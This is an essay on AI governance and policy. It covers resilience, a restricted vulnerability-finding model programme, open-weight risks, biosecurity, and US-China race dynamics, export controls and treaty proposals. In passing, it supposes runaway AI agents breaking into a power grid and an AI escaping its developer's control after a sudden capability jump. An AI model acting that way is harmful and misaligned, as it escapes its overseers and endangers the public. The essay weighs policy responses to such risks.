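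They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on restricting access or on making each model safe. They call resilience the most neglected defence, but they have an interest in saying so because their essay announced a new research organisation that will work on it. The neglect may also be ending. According to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience".

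Slow adoption also weakens their argument, because it slows defences too. A water company that takes three years to buy software will be late to install protection against AI attacks, while a criminal gang can start using new tools without a long purchasing process. Where adoption is fast, safety may not keep up. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

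### Barak on distributing power from the start

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, is more worried about who will own AI. In *All Watched Over* (2026), written in a personal capacity, he notes that better models need ever more chips, data and electricity. Power may therefore become concentrated in a few organisations, or people may hand it to the AI itself. He thinks societies can still choose otherwise, and that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the government, a safety-conscious company or a benevolent AI, because a model's good character cannot replace democracy.

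Barak argues against centralising AI now for safety and sharing it later. He compares this to revolutions that promised freedom and produced authoritarian regimes. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but notes that the dangers were also real in the McCarthy era, when there were Soviet spies, and when the NSA was collecting phone records, when there were terrorists. In hindsight, he thinks the loss of freedom in both cases was not worth it.

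He takes hope from the hobbyists of the 1970s who helped turn the computer from a corporate mainframe into a home machine. But they succeeded because computers were getting smaller and cheaper, and he says frontier AI is getting larger and more expensive. He also doesn't explain which laws or institutions would spread AI's power. His argument is more useful for judging other people's plans, for instance by asking who could revoke an emergency power.

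### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried giving defenders a head start in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure their own software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

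The model soon found flaws that people had missed for years. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 gives separate figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers:

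| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without a check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. At the rate of 75 patches in the 45 days since the launch, the remaining 455 flaws would take another nine months to patch. The true rate was probably higher, since many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some patches. Even after a flaw is patched, users remain exposed until they install the patch.

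In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic withheld them because publishing a flaw before people have patched it helps attackers. Withholding details until then is standard in the industry, but it meant outsiders had to take many of the results on trust.

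*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, partly supports both sides. It combined about 15 tests, which mostly measure whether a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

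Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but the organisations were also spending far more looking for them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere it seemed to raise fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

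These results suggest spreading the tools that find flaws as widely as possible and restricting the ability to exploit those flaws. Finding and exploiting are hard to separate completely, because Mythos Preview avoids false alarms partly by building an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes it as the first widespread release from that more powerful tier. A week earlier, Anthropic had said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had strong enough safeguards for such a release. Its solution, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was to have the public model,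 Fable 5, pass questions about cyber security and biology to an older model.

The defenders' head start therefore did not end in June, as long as the block held. It ends when attackers can get equal hacking ability from someone else. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models with that ability within 6 to 12 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download an equally capable model by about November, when many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found might still be unpatched.

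In October developers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) reconsiders the danger of open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He takes the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are fixing things. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, since defenders usually publish a flaw once they have a fix.

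Glasswing put defence first, but it was hardly decentralised, because one company chose who could use it to protect themselves. The company began with some of the richest firms in the world. In June it added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need access. In October it opened a programme that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access. OpenAI now limits access in a similar way. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that only selected customers could use the new model at first.

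A company in this position could favour its own customers or refuse a competitor. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. This would help if the body published its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

### Open-weight models as a check on power

People can use an open-weight model without applying for access. A newspaper that runs one on its own computers can search leaked documents without telling an AI company, and no official can cut off its access by threatening a supplier. Open models also make it harder for one group to plan a coup using AI that nobody else has. Barak worries that the United States is falling behind in open models.

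The same freedom makes open-weight models dangerous. Anthropic can change Fable 5's safeguards or close a customer's account, but Z.ai cannot recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. If someone discovers that the model gives good advice on making a weapon, people who have copies can still use them to get that advice.

Open weights also do less to equalise power than they seem to. If one copy of an open model needs ten chips, a newspaper with ten chips can run one copy, and a ministry with 100,000 chips can run 10,000. The ministry can read the whole country's messages while the newspaper works through one leak. Spreading AI's power would require spreading computing power too, perhaps through public datacenters that universities, courts and journalists could use.

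Delaying the release of a new model's weights could keep some of the benefits of openness at less risk. Developers could first give the model to defenders, then release the weights once the defenders had fixed the worst software flaws. This makes most sense for hacking, because a fix can spread to millions of machines. It would not help with abilities that nobody knows how to defend against.

### Attacks on the body

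Biology is the hardest case for defensive technology. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious software flaw that Mythos Preview found, but nobody can immunize people against a new virus that quickly. Buterin wants vaccines to reach people around the world within a month of an outbreak, far faster than they did for covid. Attackers may also have little to fear, because an artificial virus does not reveal who released it.

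He hopes that clean air will give people more time to respond to an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others and each round of infections takes five days. Starting from 100 cases, the sixth round, a month later, would add 100 × 3⁶, or about 73,000, new cases. If filters and ventilation halved the spread to 1.5 others per person, that round would add about 1,100.

Filters could also make compulsion unnecessary by lowering *R*, the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody took precautions. If people who take precautions infect nobody, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population takes them. That threshold is 67% when *R* is 3, but only 33% when *R* is 1.5. A government might get a third of its people to wear masks and stay at home when ill just by asking.

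The same filters would fail against a much more contagious virus. One measles case can infect 12 or more people where nobody is immune. If filters halved that to six, 100 cases would still grow to about 4.7 million in a month, and stopping the spread would require 83% of people to cooperate. Someone designing a virus to kill could aim to make it that contagious, or choose one that spreads by a route that filters don't affect.

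Some central control seems unavoidable in biology, though it need not involve watching everyone. When Buterin wrote in 2023, anyone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days. A law could require DNA manufacturers to check each order for dangerous sequences and verify each customer's identity. Like inspections of large AI datacenters, these checks would fall on a small number of businesses. They would become less effective as machines that make DNA became cheap enough to keep at home.

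### Defences that need a state

Many defences also need someone to organise and pay for them. Suppose better air filters would cost an office owner $10,000, save the owner $3,000 in sick leave, and save the rest of the city $20,000. The city would gain, but the owner wouldn't buy them. A government can solve this with a building standard or a subsidy.

Buterin recognises the problem and has helped design ways to fund such projects without central planning. In deep funding, one such method, jurors compare pairs of projects that contributed to a result, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others. These methods might suit open-source software, but they cannot run an ambulance service during a pandemic or make a landlord install filters. Even the liability rules he proposes would need honest courts to enforce them.

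States can also undermine defence, because their spies benefit from other people's weak security. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own use. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but in May a program called WannaCry used the flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where many computers lacked the patch. The NSA made the attack possible, and better management of the public health service would have prevented much of the damage.

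A law could require intelligence agencies to report the flaws they find unless an independent panel agrees to a short delay. Other defensive programmes also need limits. Testing a whole town's sewage can reveal an outbreak without identifying anyone, but testing the sewage from one house could show the police that somebody there uses drugs.

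## Rival states and the cost of restraint

A rule that slows AI developers in a democracy may do nothing to slow a rival dictatorship. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, rejected a pause for this reason on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", he said, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). His objection depends on four premises:

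1. The United States leads China by so little that a delay could cost it the lead.
2. China would not slow down too, and would use a lead to dominate other countries.
3. The country that builds the most powerful AI first gains a lasting advantage.
4. Guardrails take up enough time to matter.

If any of these is false, the objection loses much of its force.

### How far ahead American developers are

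The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Barry put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind in hacking ability. But hacking is only one ability, and American developers have stronger models they have not released.

The gap in computing power is wider. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies can get. A rough calculation converts this gap into a delay. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a country with a sixth of the computing power reaches that ability log 6 / log *k* years later. Barnett cites estimates of *k* from 3, which gives a delay of 20 months, to 60, which gives 5 months. The hacking tests fit the shorter delays. The calculation assumes that both countries use the same share of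 their chips for training and learn of new methods at the same time.

Chinese developers may also be copying American models. On the day Bessent spoke, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, for example by sending an American model millions of questions and training another model to answer in the same way. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

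People disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). China's commerce ministry credits basic research and steady investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Both governments have an interest in their answer, since Washington has imposed sanctions over stolen trade secrets and Beijing wants them lifted.

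If the American official is right, slowing American frontier development would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Blocking distillation would then protect the American lead without anyone having to rush. But if China's progress came mostly from Chinese research, its developers could keep advancing during an American slowdown and take the lead.

### What China's leaders want

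Xi Jinping has called for keeping AI "always under human control", and the Center for American Progress thinks he has a selfish reason to mean it. The Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably trusts its hold over Chinese developers and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model.

In late August, Chinese state television set two conditions for talks with the United States. The two sides should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first show that its rules work on its own companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low.

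China's treatment of its own companies is better evidence than speeches, which are easy to make. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft would ban some exports completely, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Other exports would need a licence. Companies already have to register certain transfers while they wait for the final list.

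Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, explains that a large model would need a licence if its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten best. The training threshold matches the one in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which might make it easier for China and the United States to agree on which models a treaty covers.

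But the draft would not slow Chinese developers down, because it limits only what they may transfer abroad. They can still sell foreigners access through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that a developer has already made public. Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence, but the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which also have more than 2 trillion parameters, would not, even though nobody can recall them.

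The Chinese government has also shown that it can stop a deal it opposes. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. China's leaders could therefore probably slow AI development at home if they wanted to, but so far they have used that power mainly to keep technology in the country.

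### The value of being first

Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He may be right about a three-year gap, but the measured gap is about seven months. A gap that short would matter as much only if AI progress became far faster.

Rhodium Group sees the main question in the dispute over controls as whether recursive self-improvement takes effect suddenly or gradually. If it produces a sudden jump, the leader might gain an irreversible advantage. If its effects arrive gradually, a country a few months behind loses some sales and military advantage but can recover. Widespread use may then matter more than being first. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives its models away so that it can sell the products around them and make other countries dependent.

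A sudden jump would make being first most valuable, but it would also give a developer the least time to notice that its AI was out of control. A country that won the race but lost control of its AI would gain nothing, so the third premise is a poor reason to drop precautions.

### What a 60 to 90 day wait would cost

Suppose US law imposes Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build the next one, and China imposes nothing. If each new model would double the speed of research, the wait costs a developer half its length, or 30 to 45 days. Suppose also that American developers finish three such models a year:

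| | Lead of three months | Lead of nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead after one 60-day wait | 2 months | 8 months |
| Lead after one 90-day wait | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 60-day waits use up the lead | After 1 year | After 3 years |
| 90-day waits use up the lead | After 8 months | After 2 years |

A country with a nine-month lead could follow this rule for some time without falling behind, but one with a three-month lead would soon have to get its rival to follow the rule too or abandon it.

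The calculation treats China's speed as fixed, though distillation ties it partly to America's, and assumes that every new model doubles the speed of research. If a model made research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would set research back 54 days, and a nine-month lead would be gone after only five waits. The calculation also leaves out what a developer can still do during the wait, such as selling the new model or using it to defend computer networks.

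Theft could matter more than delay. If spies copy a model's parameters, they erase its lead in a day, whether that lead was three months or nine. A law requiring developers to protect their models properly could therefore preserve more of the lead than the delay uses up.

Most other guardrails require money or computing power instead of time. If every American developer monitored all its work as heavily as OpenAI now monitors its models, using about 20% more computing power, a sixfold computing advantage over China would shrink to fivefold. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for long or repeated waits but weak for audits, incident reports and security rules.

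### Export controls and a coalition of democracies

The first response is to slow the rival. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Other countries could join later if they met its standards. In his November essay, he also supports working with China on safety, but without relaxing export controls.

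The United States has not applied its controls consistently. In December 2025, Trump decided to let China buy the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. One former official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought this might decide the race. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which suggests linking the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself. That would keep the American advantage steady rather than maximize it.

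Rhodium Group compared looser and tighter controls. Its figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies:

| Controls | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. Nvidia profits from sales to China, but his argument matters. On these figures, if tighter controls made Chinese production grow quickly, the advantage in 2030 would be fivefold, no better than with looser controls and slow growth.

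Officials check compliance through export licences and investigations, which miss many violations. Smugglers can move chips, and Chinese companies can rent them in other countries. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agency. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after the reports came out. It also issued a rule that month to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips abroad.

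At home, the effect on civil liberties depends on how the government looks for missing chips. Checking the sales records of a few large suppliers affects hardly anyone, but the location-reporting chips that Barnett recommends, or a requirement that cloud companies identify every customer, would affect many people who have nothing to do with China.

Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt civil liberties safeguards at home. This rule would be easy to enforce against a small applicant that needed chips, but much harder to enforce against the United States. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but both rely on American military protection and would hesitate to withhold these supplies.

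### An agreement with China on pace

So far the US and China have mostly agreed to talk. On 20 September, in talks in Manhattan that left out chip controls, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Beijing confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

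This hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If runaway AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, the White House could explain that it had not ordered an attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and neither side has promised to slow anything down.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. That depends on what each could gain by cheating. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, a race is worth 2, racing alone is worth 3 and holding back alone is worth 0. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3, so inspections could make a deal worthwhile by raising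 each side's confidence in the other. But if racing alone were worth 5, because the winner gained lasting dominance, each country would do better to race, whatever it expected the other to do.

Bessent's remark fits the first case. He said the United States could not pause because China would not, a reason that would no longer apply if China agreed to pause.

The most developed proposal for such a bargain is LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in October. It calls the limits on China's access to chips "throttling" and argues that the United States cannot expect China to accept a slower pace while throttling continues. If the United States offered only a ban on recursive self-improvement, China would be better off refusing, because accepting would leave it with fewer chips and without the chance to use AI to find an algorithm that makes up for the shortage.

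Under LawAI's proposal, China would accept the ban and the United States would give it equal access to the world's chips. Until then, the United States would keep the controls as leverage. LawAI cites the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons so that neither had to fear domination. Not everyone in Beijing finds this reassuring. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls mentioning that history at a meeting there, and his Chinese counterpart replying that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

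LawAI explains well why China would refuse the deal Amodei wants, but not how either side would verify that the other was complying. Satellites that could count missile silos cannot show whether an AI model is rewriting its own training software. Verification matters more under LawAI's plan than under export controls, because equal capability leaves no margin for error. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, two equally capable rivals who know they are equal take no precautions unless something outside the model restrains them.

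In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a way to check compliance, much like the training limits and monitored chips in Barnett's plan. They would also prohibit research towards superintelligence. They believe this approach would work with today's technology, though better training methods could undermine it, and they concede that the political will does not exist.

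Chips are also an awkward incentive. If China broke the ban after receiving a million of them, the United States could stop further sales but could not recover the chips already delivered. It could limit this risk by delivering them in stages, or by renting China computing power in datacenters that Washington could switch off. The United States would like having that control, but China would dislike it.

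The ban on research is the most worrying part for civil liberties, because governments might have to monitor scientists to enforce it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, has listed the possibility that such an agreement could enable authoritarianism among the problems it still has to explore. The trade would also give chips to China, which already uses AI to watch its citizens, and a deal on pace would not restrict that use. American negotiators could ask for limits on it, but China would probably refuse to discuss them.

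### Continued racing

If the United States and China keep racing, they will have no commitments to verify. Each relies on spies and published tests to judge the other's progress, and may overestimate it. The usual penalty for stealing or copying models is a sanction, which invites a sanction in return. In October Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing threatened to take "all necessary measures" in response.

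Racing spares a state the disadvantage of stopping alone, and it brings medicines and other benefits sooner. It is also the easiest course because it requires no negotiation. However, it leaves companies to decide how much risk to take while their governments press them to hurry. LawAI raises a worse possibility, that China might consider attacking the chip factories in Taiwan if it believed the United States was about to gain permanent military supremacy.

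The race also affects people who aren't involved in building AI. A government that treats AI as a contest for survival will be able to argue more easily for secret programmes and will be less willing to let its suppliers refuse military or surveillance work.

### Rivalry as an excuse

Critics think officials and companies use competition with China to justify policies they want anyway. A company that dislikes audits can warn that they would help Beijing, and an intelligence agency can say the same about warrants. If both arguments succeeded, developers would face weak rules and the state would have wide powers, which is the combination that supporters of guardrails fear most.

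Recent American policy partly supports this suspicion. Congress has not passed a law to control frontier models, but the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, American developers can lose their main products with little notice. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

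The administration has since run what the Center for American Progress calls a secret licensing system, which exempts Chinese open-weight models. Because the government restricts American models more than Chinese ones, fear of China is unlikely to be its only motive. The think tank attributes the government's failure to act against the Chinese models to pressure from American technology companies, many of which use them.

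The rivalry with China is real. Chinese models are close behind, and Beijing has not offered to slow down. But each exemption or power should be judged by whether it would affect that contest. A long wait between models could reduce the United States' lead, so a proposal for one should address the objection, either through the length of the wait or through an agreement that binds both sides. Rules against theft would help protect the lead, and a ban on buying Americans' location records would not speed up Chinese developers.

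Some surveillance powers help against China, such as searches for the victims of Chinese hackers, but a narrow rule could allow those. Rivalry also does not justify keeping the rules secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had still not published its licensing framework and that nobody outside the administration could be sure which models it covered. The administration could publish the framework without the details that would help an attacker, and this would not delay American developers.
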